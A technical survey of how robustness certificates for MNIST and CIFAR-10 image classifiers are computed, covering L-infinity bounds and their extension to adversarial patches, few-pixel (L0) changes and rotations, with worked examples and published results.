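# Certifying MNIST and CIFAR-10 image classifiers against adversarial patches, few-pixel (L0) changes and rotations

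## What a robustness certificate proves, and how it is computed for the L-infinity ball

Robustness certification tries to prove that a limited change to an input cannot change a neural network's answer. It grew out of the discovery of adversarial examples, which are images that a network misclassifies even though they look like ordinary images to a person. Researchers proposed many defences, and stronger attacks later broke a good number of them. A certificate proves, for one image and one stated kind of attack, that no attack of that kind can change the classifier's answer, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. Most certification methods were first developed for an attacker who shifts every pixel by a small amount. This report covers that simpler case first because patches, few-pixel changes and rotations all require changes to those methods.

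### The classifier, the attacker and the margin

An image classifier is a function f that takes the pixel values of an image x and returns one score for each class. Its answer is the class with the highest score. MNIST consists of handwritten digits in 28 × 28 grey pixels, so a classifier for it takes 784 numbers as input. CIFAR-10 consists of 32 × 32 colour photographs of objects such as cats and trucks, with three colour values per pixel, so a classifier for it takes 3,072 numbers. Both datasets have ten classes and 10,000 test images, and researchers usually scale the pixel values to run from 0 to 1.

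A threat model states what the attacker may change and by how much. The perturbation set contains every image the attacker can produce from a given image under that threat model. For the standard threat model, this set is the L-infinity ball, which contains every image whose pixels each differ from the original by at most ε. Typical values are ε = 0.1 on MNIST and ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, where 8/255 means eight steps on the usual 256-level colour scale. The ball contains too many images to check one by one. Even if each MNIST pixel could take only two values, there would be 2⁷⁸⁴ of them, as Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) point out in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*.

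Verifiers work with the margin instead. If t is the true class and j is a rival, the margin at an attacked image x′ is

fₜ(x′) − fⱼ(x′).

The classifier outputs t as long as t's margin over each of the nine other classes is positive. Verification therefore means minimising each margin over the perturbation set. If all nine minima are positive, the image has a certificate. Most practical methods compute lower bounds on these minima instead, which is enough if all nine bounds are positive.

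A certificate proves that the classifier's answer is stable, not that it is correct. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) notes that a classifier can be confidently wrong about an image and still have a valid certificate there. Published scores therefore count only certified images that the classifier also gets right.

### Soundness, completeness and three kinds of accuracy

A verifier is sound if it never certifies an input that is not robust. It is complete if, given enough time, it finds either a proof of robustness or a successful attack for every input. An incomplete verifier may return "unknown", either because an attack exists or because its bounds were too loose to prove robustness. Complete verification of networks built from ReLUs (units that replace negative numbers with zero) is NP-complete, so every known complete method takes exponential time in the worst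 case. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of the field, describes the result as a trade-off between scalability and tightness.

Rounding can also affect soundness, because many verifiers reason about exact real numbers while networks run on floating-point numbers. The organisers of the field's annual contest met this problem when they judged the attacks that verifiers submitted. As Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, an attack extremely close to the boundary between success and failure can change status depending on the numerical details of the computation.

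Papers in this area report three accuracy figures. Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked test images that the classifier gets right. Accuracy under attack is the share it still gets right after a researcher has run a particular attack on every image. The usual choice is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly nudges the pixels in the direction that most increases the classifier's error and moves the result back into the ball whenever it leaves. This figure is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, because a better attack might succeed where PGD failed. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier gets right and that a verifier has proved robust. It is a lower bound, since some of the remaining images might be provable with a better verifier.

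PGD can miss an adversarial image even on a small network. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) shows an MNIST "eight" for which 200 steps of PGD from ten random starting points found no misclassified image at ε = 0.1. Exhaustive search then found an image in the same ball that the network classified as a "two".

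In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) measured all of these quantities on the same networks. The table shows their error rates converted to accuracies. Its fifth column combines PGD with the attacks their verifier found.

| Network | ε | Clean | Under PGD | Under all attacks found | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional | 0.1 | 98.11% | 95.89% | 95.62% | 95.62% |
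| MNIST, one hidden layer | 0.1 | 95.82% | 88.49% | 85.64% | 69.19% |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 2/255 | 60.86% | 51.77% | 50.16% | 49.80% |

For the small convolutional MNIST network, the two bounds are equal, so the exact robust accuracy is 95.62%. For the network with one hidden layer, robust accuracy is between 69.19% and 85.64%. Part of that gap is due to the verifier, since a different verifier certified 372 of the test images on which this one timed out.

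### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is among the simplest sound verifiers. It starts from a box, a set in which each pixel varies independently within its own interval. The L-infinity ball is a box. IBP then computes an interval for every neuron, layer by layer, up to the scores.

A linear layer computes Wx + b, where W is a matrix of weights and b a vector of constants. If the inputs have interval centres μ and half-widths r, then the outputs have

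centres Wμ + b and half-widths |W|r,

where |W| is W with all its minus signs removed. The signs drop out because the worst case pushes each input up or down according to the sign of its weight, and so every input adds to the width. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so it turns the interval [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. By Gowal and colleagues' estimate the whole computation costs about as much as running the network twice.

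As a small example, suppose an image has two pixels, x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4, and a network has two neurons that compute z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂. Applying a ReLU to each gives h₁ and h₂, the scores for classes A and B. On the clean image the scores are 1.0 and 0.2, so the network classifies the image as A with a margin of 0.8.

Now let ε = 0.1. Both neurons have a half-width of 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, so z₁ lies in [0.8, 1.2] and z₂ lies in [0, 0.4]. The ReLUs leave both intervals unchanged. Class A scores at least 0.8 and class B at most 0.4, so the margin is at least 0.4. This certifies that no change of up to 0.1 per pixel can make the network predict B.

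This bound of 0.4 is lower than the true minimum margin, which is 0.6. Neither ReLU changes its input inside this box, so the margin equals (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, which is at least 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. The interval calculation gives 0.4 because it sets x₁ to 0.5 for the lowest score of class A and to 0.7 for the highest score of class B, although x₁ can only have one value in a single image. Giving each neuron a separate interval discards the fact that both neurons depend on x₁.

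Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, express this loss in terms of the weight matrices. For two linear layers W₁ and W₂, the exact half-widths come from |W₂W₁|, where terms of opposite sign can cancel before the absolute value is taken. IBP uses |W₂||W₁|, which prevents this cancellation by taking the absolute value of each matrix first. The errors build up through the layers. For untrained networks made only of linear layers, Mao and colleagues prove that the ratio of the exact half-width to IBP's shrinks polynomially as the network gets wider and exponentially as it gets deeper.

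With a larger ball, the loss prevents IBP from certifying the small network. At ε = 0.25, z₁ lies in [0.5, 1.5] and z₂ in [−0.3, 0.7]. IBP's lower bound on the margin is therefore 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2, which is too low to prove robustness. The image is nevertheless robust, because the true minimum margin is 0.3.

One remedy is to train the network so that IBP gives tighter bounds. Gowal and colleagues trained networks on a mixture of the ordinary loss and a loss computed from the worst scores that IBP allows, with the true class at its lower bound and every other class at its upper bound. They began with ordinary training and ε = 0, then gradually increased both ε and the weight of the worst-case loss. The resulting networks had fairly tight IBP bounds. Certified accuracy reached 97.77% on MNIST at ε = 0.1, 91.95% at ε = 0.3, and 32.04% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The researchers computed these figures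 with a much slower complete verifier and counted any image it could not settle in the time allowed as a failure. Training this way substantially lowers clean accuracy, which Mao and colleagues attribute to the constraints that tight intervals place on the weights.

### Linear bound propagation and concretisation

The other remedy is to track how neurons depend on one another. Linear bound propagation does this by bounding each neuron with linear expressions in the neurons before it, rather than with two fixed numbers. The best-known versions are CROWN, which Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, and DeepPoly, by Singh and colleagues.

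Linear layers need no approximation. ReLUs need it only when their input can take either sign. Suppose a ReLU's input z ranges over [l, u] with l below zero and u above. Its output then lies below the straight line

u(z − l)/(u − l),

which joins the ReLU's values at the two ends of the interval. It also lies above the line λz for any λ between 0 and 1. DeepPoly sets λ to 0 or 1, whichever leaves the smaller area between the two lines.

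To find a lower bound on the margin, the verifier starts at the output and works backwards. Wherever a neuron appears with a positive coefficient, the verifier replaces it with its lower line; wherever the coefficient is negative, it uses the upper line. After the last replacement only pixels remain, and the margin has a lower bound of the form

a₁x′₁ + a₂x′₂ + … + aₙx′ₙ + c,

which holds for every image x′ in the perturbation set.

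Concretisation turns this expression into a number by minimising it over the perturbation set. For the L-infinity ball, write each attacked pixel as x′ᵢ = xᵢ + δᵢ, where δᵢ lies between −ε and ε. The attacker can choose every δᵢ without regard to the others, so the minimum of the sum is the sum of the separate minima. A pixel with a positive coefficient does the most damage at δᵢ = −ε, and one with a negative coefficient at δᵢ = +ε. Either way it lowers the total by ε|aᵢ|. The smallest value is therefore

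a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ + c − ε(|a₁| + … + |aₙ|).

If some pixels' intervals extend beyond the valid range from 0 to 1, the verifier can clip them to that range and minimise pixel by pixel in the same way.

In the two-pixel network at ε = 0.25, z₁ is always positive, so h₁ = z₁ exactly. Since z₂ lies in [−0.3, 0.7], the upper line for h₂ is 0.7z₂ + 0.21. The margin h₁ − h₂ is then at least

(x₁ + x₂) − 0.7(x₁ − x₂) − 0.21 = 0.3x₁ + 1.7x₂ − 0.21.

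At the original image this expression equals 0.65. Concretisation subtracts 0.25 × (0.3 + 1.7) = 0.5, which leaves 0.15. This is positive, so linear bounds certify the image at this ε, where IBP fails. IBP certifies the image up to ε = 0.2 and linear bounds up to ε = 0.3, while the true limit is 0.4.

The shape of the perturbation set enters the calculation at the concretisation step. This step is repeated, because the intervals [l, u] for the hidden neurons usually come from applying the same procedure to earlier layers. Zhang and colleagues give a closed formula for every Lp ball with p ≥ 1, including the L-infinity ball. Patches, arbitrary changes to a few pixels, and rotations each need their own minimisation at this step.

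*On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods* (Tang, 2022) describes IBP and CROWN as settings of one algorithm, which differ in how many layers back the linear expressions go before the verifier turns them into numbers. Going all the way back takes more computation, but in 2018 CROWN could still handle a network of over 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. The bounds can still be loose on networks that were not trained for verification. Tjeng and colleagues computed the exact size of the smallest successful attack on small MNIST networks, and the best bound from the incomplete methods they compared was less than half that size.

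### Mixed-integer programming

A complete verifier has to treat the ReLUs exactly. Mixed-integer programming does this by giving each uncertain ReLU, meaning one that could be either on or off within the ball, a variable a that is 0 when the unit is off and 1 when it is on. For an input z in [l, u], four linear constraints then force the output y to equal max(0, z): y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ ua and y ≤ z − l(1 − a). A general-purpose solver minimises the margin under these constraints. A positive minimum is a certificate. If the minimum is negative, the solver also returns an image in the ball that the network misclassifies. The method requires the perturbation set to be a polyhedron (a set with flat faces) or a union of polyhedra, and the L-infinity ball is a polyhedron. The running time depends mostly on the number of uncertain ReLUs. In one of Tjeng and colleagues' MNIST networks, only about 312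 of 48,064 ReLUs were uncertain for an average image. They also compared two networks of identical design, one trained to be easy to verify and the other trained against PGD. The first had 121 uncertain ReLUs on average and took 3.5 seconds per image, while the second had 546 and took 136 seconds.

### Branch and bound

When the bounds cannot settle a problem, branch and bound achieves completeness by splitting it into smaller pieces and bounding each one separately. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) shows that several earlier complete verifiers are special cases of this scheme. The verifier can split the range of a pixel in two, or it can split an uncertain ReLU into its "on" and "off" cases. It discards every piece whose lower bound on the margin is positive and keeps splitting the rest until no piece remains or it finds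 a successful attack. In the two-pixel network at ε = 0.35, linear bounds give a lower bound of −0.15 on the margin, which is inconclusive. Splitting on h₂ solves the problem in one step. If the unit is on, the margin is 2x₂, which is at least 0.1, and if it is off, the margin is x₁ + x₂, which is at least 0.3. Larger networks may need many splits, as each uncertain ReLU can double the number of pieces. The verifier that won the 2026 contest, α,β-CROWN, reduces that number by using graphics processors to compute tighter linear bounds, whose slopes it tunes by gradient ascent. Ladner and colleagues report that it also uses mixed-integer programming for smaller networks.

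## How patches, few-pixel changes and rotations differ from the L-infinity ball

An L-infinity attacker may change every pixel, but only slightly. Each pixel's limits are independent of the other pixels, so the perturbation set is a box, which both IBP and concretisation exploit. Patches, few-pixel changes and rotations can alter individual pixels much more. With a patch or a few-pixel change, a pixel can go from black to white, but most of the image stays the same. A rotation can alter almost every pixel by a large amount, but a single number, the angle, determines all the changes.

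### Patches

Brown, Mané and colleagues introduced the adversarial patch in *Adversarial Patch* (2017), dropping the usual requirement that an attack be hard to see. They designed a printable sticker that makes a classifier output "toaster". To design it, they pasted the patch into many photographs at random positions, sizes and angles, and used gradient descent to raise the average probability of "toaster". In their demonstration, a network classified a photograph of a banana on a table as a banana with 97% confidence, but output "toaster" with 99% confidence when the sticker was also on the table.

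Such a patch works on any scene. Later attackers fitted the patch to a single image, which allows it to be smaller. *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (Sharma, Bian and colleagues, 2022) describes an early example called LaVAN. *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) reports that LaVAN reduced accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, to 0% with a patch covering about 2% of the image.

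Two early patch defences tried to clean up the image before classifying it. In *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020) broke both by accounting for the clean-up step when they computed the attack. Accuracy on ImageNet fell from 78% to 14% for one defence and from 56% to 13% for the other, even though the patch could only sit in a corner. The researchers then turned to certified defences.

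A patched image has the form

x′ = (1 − p) ⊙ x + p ⊙ δ,

where the mask p is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, δ is the new content, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The perturbation set contains every x′ that results from placing an n × n square anywhere in the image and filling it with any valid pixel values. In an m × m image the square has m − n + 1 possible positions in each direction, so there are (m − n + 1)² positions in total. For a 5 × 5 patch that makes 24² = 576 positions on MNIST and 28² = 784 on CIFAR-10. (The second number happens to equal the number of pixels in an MNIST image.)

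For any one position, the set is a box in which pixels inside the square range from 0 to 1 and all the others keep their original value. The full perturbation set is therefore a union of 576 boxes with 25 free values each on MNIST, and of 784 boxes with 75 free values each on CIFAR-10, where every pixel has three colour values. A certificate for squares also covers any shape that fits inside one, as Chiang and colleagues note, because the attacker may leave part of the square unchanged.

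### Few-pixel changes

Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, tested how often an attacker can fool a classifier by changing a single pixel. Their method starts with 400 candidate changes, each a position and a colour. In each of up to 100 rounds, it combines existing candidates into 400 new ones, and each new candidate replaces an old one only if it works better. The method needs only the classifier's output probabilities. On the original CIFAR-10 test set, changing one pixel fooled three common networks on 22.60%, 35.20% and 31.40% of the images. Success rates were between 63% and 73% on a noisier version of the dataset, where the attack was also less restricted.

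The perturbation set for this kind of attack is the L0 ball. It contains every image that differs from x in at most t pixels, where t now stands for a number of pixels and each changed pixel may take any valid value:

{x′ : the number of pixels i with x′ᵢ ≠ xᵢ is at most t}.

Su and colleagues illustrate the shape of the L0 ball with a three-pixel image, which is a point in three-dimensional space. An attacker who can change one pixel can move the point along any of three perpendicular lines that cross at the original image. An attacker who can change two pixels can reach any point on three planes through the original image. In general, the ball is a union of flat pieces, one for each choice of t pixels (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025, *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks*). An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so its ball has C(784, t) pieces, or about 2.4 ×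 10¹² for t = 5 (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026, *FocusBranch*). The same calculation for the 1,024 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image gives about 9.3 × 10¹².

This structure also makes gradient attacks less reliable. A gradient shows how to adjust a pixel's value, but the attacker must also make a discrete choice of which pixels to change. *Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) tested attacks that could change 50 of the 50,176 pixels in an ImageNet photograph. On one network, a version of PGD with full access to the weights produced an error rate of 87.0%, while random search, which used only the network's scores, reached 98.2%. Accuracy under PGD can therefore be well above the true robust accuracy for the L0 ball.

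### Rotations

Small rotations were already known to fool networks when *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) systematically studied rotations and translations (sideways or vertical shifts). It allowed rotations of up to 30° either way and shifts of up to 3 pixels, and tested every image on a grid of 31 angles and 25 shifts. The accuracy of ordinary networks dropped from 99% to 26% on MNIST and from 93% to 3% on CIFAR-10. PGD on the angle and the shift was a much weaker attack than this grid search, because the classifier's error has many peaks over this range and the gradient leads to a nearby one, which may not be the highest.

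With the centre of the image at (0, 0), a rotation by θ moves the point (u, v) to

u′ = u cos θ − v sin θ,
v′ = u sin θ + v cos θ.

Rotating an image about its centre by an angle θ multiplies each point's coordinates by the matrix with rows (cos θ, −sin θ) and (sin θ, cos θ). Points farther from the centre move farther. At 30°, a point 13 pixels from the centre, near the edge of an MNIST image, ends up about 6.7 pixels from where it started.

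To compute the rotated image, software works backwards. For each pixel of the new image it applies the inverse matrix, with rows (cos θ, sin θ) and (−sin θ, cos θ), to find where in the original image that pixel came from. This source point usually lies between pixels, so the software averages the four pixels around it, a method known as bilinear interpolation. If the source point lies a fraction r of the way from column i to column i + 1, and a fraction s of the way from row j to row j + 1, the new value is

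(1 − r)(1 − s) pᵢ,ⱼ + r(1 − s) pᵢ₊₁,ⱼ + (1 − r)s pᵢ,ⱼ₊₁ + rs pᵢ₊₁,ⱼ₊₁,

where p holds the original pixel values. Take the pixel at (13, 0) and an angle of 30°. Its source point is (11.26, −6.5), so r = 0.26 and s = 0.5. The two nearer pixels, at (11, −7) and (11, −6), each get a weight of 0.37, and the two at (12, −7) and (12, −6) get 0.13 each. Where the source point falls outside the original image, Engstrom and colleagues fill in black.

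The perturbation set for rotations between −30° and 30° contains one image for each angle, so it forms a curve in the 784-dimensional space of MNIST images. The curve bends because the source points depend on the sine and cosine of the angle, and the interpolation multiplies their coordinates together. It can also have kinks where a source point crosses into a new group of four pixels. In *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, Balunović, Baader and colleagues (2019) follow one pixel of an MNIST digit as the angle grows. Its value is 0.98 at 0.1 radians (about 6°) and 0.92 at 0.4 radians (about 23°), but only 0.44 at 0.7 radians (about 40°).

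If the attacker could choose only from a fixed list of angles, running the network on each rotated image and finding no errors would prove robustness. With a continuous range, the network could still misclassify the image at an angle between two tested ones. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) also notes that simple linear constraints on the pixels can describe the L-infinity ball and a patch in a known position, but not a set of rotated images.

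### None of the three sets is convex

A convex set contains the midpoint of any two of its members. Unlike the L-infinity ball, the sets of images produced by patches, few-pixel changes and rotations are not convex, except in special cases such as a patch as large as the image.

If an attacker can change one pixel of the two-pixel image (0.6, 0.4), the L0 ball contains both (1, 0.4) and (0.6, 1). It does not contain their midpoint, (0.8, 0.7), because that differs from the original image in both pixels.

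A patch attack on a black image can place a white square in the top left corner or in the bottom right. The midpoint of the two resulting images has a grey square in both of those corners, which no single patch can produce.

If a black image has one white pixel, 13 pixels above the centre, rotating the image by 30° one way or the other moves the white spot 6.5 pixels to the left or right. The midpoint of the two rotated images has two fainter spots, 13 pixels apart, so it is not a rotation of the original, which has only one spot.

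Convexity matters because most verifiers that scale to larger networks analyze convex sets. As Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen point out, this loses no precision at the input when the perturbation set is itself convex. Otherwise, the verifier has to enclose the perturbation set in a larger convex set. The network may misclassify some of the added images, and then the verifier cannot certify the original image even if no real attack exists.

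### Enclosing each set in one box

A box, the simplest convex enclosure and one that IBP can start from directly, is too loose to be useful against a patch that can appear anywhere in the image. Every pixel lies inside at least one of the possible squares, so every pixel's interval runs from 0 to 1, and the smallest box containing the perturbation set is the whole image space. Only a classifier that gives every image the same label could be certified over that box. The same happens with the L0 ball, even at t = 1, because the attacker may choose any pixel.

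For example, suppose a 3 × 3 image is all white (every pixel is 1) and a classifier's margin is the sum of the pixels minus 4.5, which is 4.5 for this image. A 2 × 2 patch can turn at most four pixels black (0), which lowers the margin to 0.5, so the classifier is robust to the patch. The single box enclosing all the patched images also contains the all-black image, whose margin is −4.5, so a bound over that box can't certify the image. Bounding the margin separately for each of the four patch positions gives 0.5 each time and certifies it.

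Checking each position separately is feasible for a 5 × 5 patch on MNIST, which requires 576 boxes, but far harder for few-pixel changes. At a million pixel sets per second, a verifier would need 28 days for one MNIST image at t = 5. Verifiers for the L0 ball therefore handle many pixel sets together, or use the ball's convex hull, which is much smaller than its bounding box.

For a rotation, the enclosing box is usually smaller than the whole image space. Each pixel gets the range of values it takes between −30° and 30°. The box does not require all pixels to share one angle, so one pixel may take its value at −30° while its neighbour takes its value at 12°. In the example with one white pixel, the spot sweeps out an arc almost 14 places long. The box contains an image in which the entire arc is bright, and also an all-black image, because each pixel on the arc is black at some angle. Durand,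 Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, make the same objection to using a very large norm ball for such transformations. The ball may contain all the transformed images, but it drops the constraint that defines them.

Balunović and colleagues measured how much this weakens certification. With a separate interval for each pixel, they certified 7.1% of the correctly classified MNIST images against rotations of up to 30°. When they instead bounded each pixel by linear expressions in the angle, they certified 87.8%. On CIFAR-10, with rotations of up to 10°, the two methods certified 28.4% and 87.8%. Ignoring how each pixel depends on the angle may not explain the whole gap, because the intervals came from bounding each step of the rotation in turn, which can make them wider than the pixel's true range.

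Splitting the range of angles helps because each piece then has narrower intervals. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (2022) relies on this, since interval bounds are fast enough to compute for many pieces. The pieces must be small because a pixel 13 places from the centre moves one full place in about 4.4°, and at the edge of a pen stroke that shift can turn a black pixel white.

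The table compares the four perturbation sets. The number of free values refers to a single piece, with MNIST first and CIFAR-10 second.

| Perturbation set | Pieces, MNIST | Pieces, CIFAR-10 | Free values | Smallest enclosing box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity ball | 1 box | 1 box | 784 / 3,072 | the ball itself |
| 5 × 5 patch | 576 boxes | 784 boxes | 25 / 75 | whole image space |
| L0 ball, t = 5 | 2.4 × 10¹² | 9.3 × 10¹² | 5 / 15 | whole image space |
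| Rotation | 1 curve | 1 curve | 1 (the angle) | a separate range for each pixel |

### Which certificates cover other attacks

An n × n patch changes at most n² pixels, so every patched image lies in the L0 ball with t = n². A certificate for that ball also covers the patch. For n = 1, the two threat models are identical.

This is an inefficient way to certify against larger patches. A 5 × 5 patch requires t = 25, and an MNIST image has about 10⁴⁷ sets of 25 pixels, of which only 576 are 5 × 5 squares. A proof for five pixels, a setting in which Deng and colleagues test their verifier, covers a 2 × 2 patch but not a 3 × 3 one. When Levine and Feizi applied an existing L0 certificate to 5 × 5 patches on CIFAR-10, it certified far fewer images than the method they designed for patches.

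Conversely, a patch certificate does not cover the L0 ball. Suppose the margin for the all-white 3 × 3 image is now the sum of the four corner pixels minus 2.5, or 1.5 before any change. A 2 × 2 patch always contains exactly one corner, so the margin stays at 0.5 or above. An attacker who may change any two pixels can blacken two corners and lower the margin to −0.5.

L0 results on colour images also depend on whether the limit applies to pixels, each of which has three colour values, or to individual colour values. Croce and colleagues describe these as two threat models that are "not directly comparable". On one CIFAR-10 network, their attack produced an error rate of 85.7% when it could change 24 pixels and 63.4% when it could change 24 colour values. On another network, the rates were 81.0% and 38.3%.

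A proof that covers changes to any t pixels also covers changes to any t colour values, because those values lie in at most t pixels. On CIFAR-10, where each pixel has three colour values, covering t whole pixels requires a proof for 3t values. MNIST has one value per pixel, so the number of changed pixels equals the number of changed values.

Rotated images usually fall outside the other sets, because rotation changes far more pixels than a patch or a small L0 ball allows, and by more than a typical ε. Engstrom and colleagues found that training a network against L-infinity attacks did not make it robust to rotations and translations, and that combining both kinds of attack reduced accuracy further than either did alone.

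### Three views of how to get a proof

Researchers disagree about which part of the problem to change: the verifier, the training or the classifier itself.

Some researchers hold that a verifier should work on the network people intend to use, however they trained it. Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation*, call this "the more challenging general case" and focus on describing the set of rotated images more tightly. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, want to verify networks that detect runways during landing, and they certify networks that had no special training against rotation. For few-pixel attacks, Deng and colleagues split the L0 ball until they have either a proof or a successful attack. *Robustness Verification against Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite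 Relaxation* (2026) treats the patch position as another unknown in the optimisation instead of checking positions one by one. This kind of verification doesn't change the network's clean accuracy, but it is computationally difficult because an ordinary network may have loose bounds, and the perturbation set adds further looseness or a very large number of cases.

Chiang and colleagues favour what they call "certificate training", which means training the network so that a fast verifier succeeds on it, as Gowal and colleagues did with IBP for the L-infinity ball. For patches, they compute the training loss from the worst margin over many patch positions. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* applies the same idea to rotation, with a verifier fast enough to run during training. The network has to satisfy the verifier as well as classify images, and for the L-infinity ball this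 added requirement already lowers clean accuracy.

Levine and Feizi instead build a classifier that can be certified from its structure. They object that interval training for patches is slow and performs poorly on anything harder than MNIST. Their base network classifies many copies of the image, each with most of the pixels hidden, and the classifier outputs the most common answer. A patch can affect only the copies in which part of it is visible. If the winning class leads by more votes than those copies could shift, no patch can change the result. The proof requires no bounds on the neurons, so the base network can be any size. However, it applies only to the vote, so users have to deploy the whole voting classifier and run the base network on every copy.

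## Verifying an existing network against changes to a few pixels

Direct verification can show how many altered pixels an existing image classifier can withstand, without retraining or replacing it. It doesn't lower clean accuracy or add the computation that a voting classifier needs each time it runs. For several test images, Deng and colleagues proved that no change to t pixels fools the network and also found a successful attack that changes t + 1 pixels, so t + 1 is the minimum an attacker needs to change.

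Direct verification must prove a separate certificate for each image, which can take from under a second to several hours. It is therefore better suited to evaluating a network on a test set than to protecting every new image once the network is in use.

### The top-t rule

Linear bound propagation can handle the L0 ball if the verifier changes the concretisation step. This step minimises the linear lower bound on the margin, a₁x′₁ + a₂x′₂ + … + aₙx′ₙ + c, over the perturbation set. An L0 attacker can set up to t pixels to any values between 0 and 1. If aᵢ is positive, the attacker lowers the bound most by turning pixel i black, which reduces it by aᵢxᵢ. If aᵢ is negative, the attacker lowers it most by turning the pixel white, which reduces it by |aᵢ|(1 − xᵢ). This largest possible reduction is the pixel's contribution, dᵢ.

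At most t pixels differ from the original, and none of them can lower the expression by more than its contribution. The total drop is therefore at most the sum of the t largest contributions. The attacker can achieve exactly this drop by changing those t pixels to their worst values, so the minimum is

(value at the original image) − (sum of the t largest dᵢ).

The maximum works the same way: the verifier computes the largest increase each pixel can cause and adds the t largest.

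For example, take a four-pixel image (0.9, 0.2, 0.5, 0.6) and the expression 0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ + 0.2x₃ + 0.5x₄. The expression equals 0.75 at this image, and changing each pixel can lower it by at most 0.45, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3, respectively. With one change the minimum is 0.75 − 0.45 = 0.3, which is a certificate because it is positive. With two changes the minimum is 0.75 − 0.85 = −0.1, which is inconclusive because the expression is only a lower bound on the margin.

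For an MNIST image at t = 5, the rule only has to find the five largest of 784 contributions, without listing the sets of pixels the attacker could choose. This takes about as much work as adding up all 784 contributions.

### From the first layer to the whole network

In 2020, Chiang and colleagues used an early form of this rule for the first layer only, where each neuron is a weighted sum of pixels, and ordinary interval bounds after that. They used the t largest absolute weights instead of the t largest contributions. This is sound when pixels run from 0 to 1, but it ignores their current values, so it allows for impossible changes such as making a white pixel brighter. In the four-pixel example, their version would subtract 1.0 for two changes instead of 0.85.

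Such loose bounds rarely certify an ordinary network, so Chiang and colleagues trained networks to be certifiable with them. They present the results as preliminary. Each table cell gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy.

| Network trained for the bound | t = 1 | t = 4 | t = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 98.4% / 96.0% | 97.8% / 90.8% | 95.2% / 86.8% |
| MNIST, convolutional, 3 × 3 filters | 97.0% / 88.3% | 92.7% / 75.9% | not reported |
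| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 48.4% / 40.0% | 42.2% / 31.2% | 37.0% / 25.6% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional, 13 × 13 filters | 38.6% / 29.7% | 28.1% / 19.6% | 22.4% / 15.3% |

The certified figures were higher than those of randomised ablation (a voting method) on MNIST but lower on CIFAR-10. Convolutional networks did worse than fully connected ones, although they usually classify images better. A neuron with a 3 × 3 filter takes input from only nine pixels, so four arbitrary pixel changes can overwrite almost half of its input. Chiang and colleagues enlarged the first-layer filters to reduce this effect, but the fully connected networks still did much better.

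Also in 2020, Xu, Shi and colleagues built the rule into auto_LiRPA, a software library for linear bound propagation. The library traces each neuron's linear bounds back to the pixels and applies the rule there, so the verifier no longer has to switch to intervals after the first layer. The mathematics is sound, but the code is written for input values between 0 and 1, which makes it unsound for the many networks whose rescaled inputs fall outside this range. Deng and colleagues found that auto_LiRPA reported some images as verified even though other tools had found attacks on them.

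Colour images need another correction, because an attacker who controls a pixel can change all of its colour values at once. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) extends the rule to any range of input values and to pixels with several colour channels. The verifier adds up the contributions of each pixel's three colour values, then picks the t pixels with the largest totals. Suppose one pixel's colour values contribute 0.3, 0 and 0, and another's contribute 0.2 each. Ranking individual colour values would subtract only 0.3 for one change, but an attacker who changes the whole second pixel can lower the expression by 0.6.

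Even in this form, the rule by itself often fails to certify a robust image. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen applied it to the first 100 test images for several networks at t = 1, the smallest possible attack. A complete verifier had already established which images were robust. On a fully connected MNIST network, the rule certified 94 of the 97 robust images. On four convolutional MNIST networks, it certified 36 of 95, 57 of 93, 43 of 94 and 0 of 94. On a convolutional CIFAR-10 network, it certified none of the 61.

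### The convex hull of the L0 ball

The L0 ball is not convex, but this does not explain the rule's failures. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen worked out the smallest convex set that contains the ball, and their result shows that the rule is already exact for that set.

Their theorem measures how far each pixel has moved as a fraction of the distance it could have moved in that direction. If pixel i became brighter, this fraction is

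δᵢ = (x′ᵢ − xᵢ) / (1 − xᵢ),

and if it became darker,

δᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) / xᵢ.

An unchanged pixel has δᵢ = 0, and a pixel that has gone all the way to black or white has δᵢ = 1. The convex hull of the L0 ball consists of all images that satisfy two conditions: every pixel lies between 0 and 1, and

δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₙ ≤ t.

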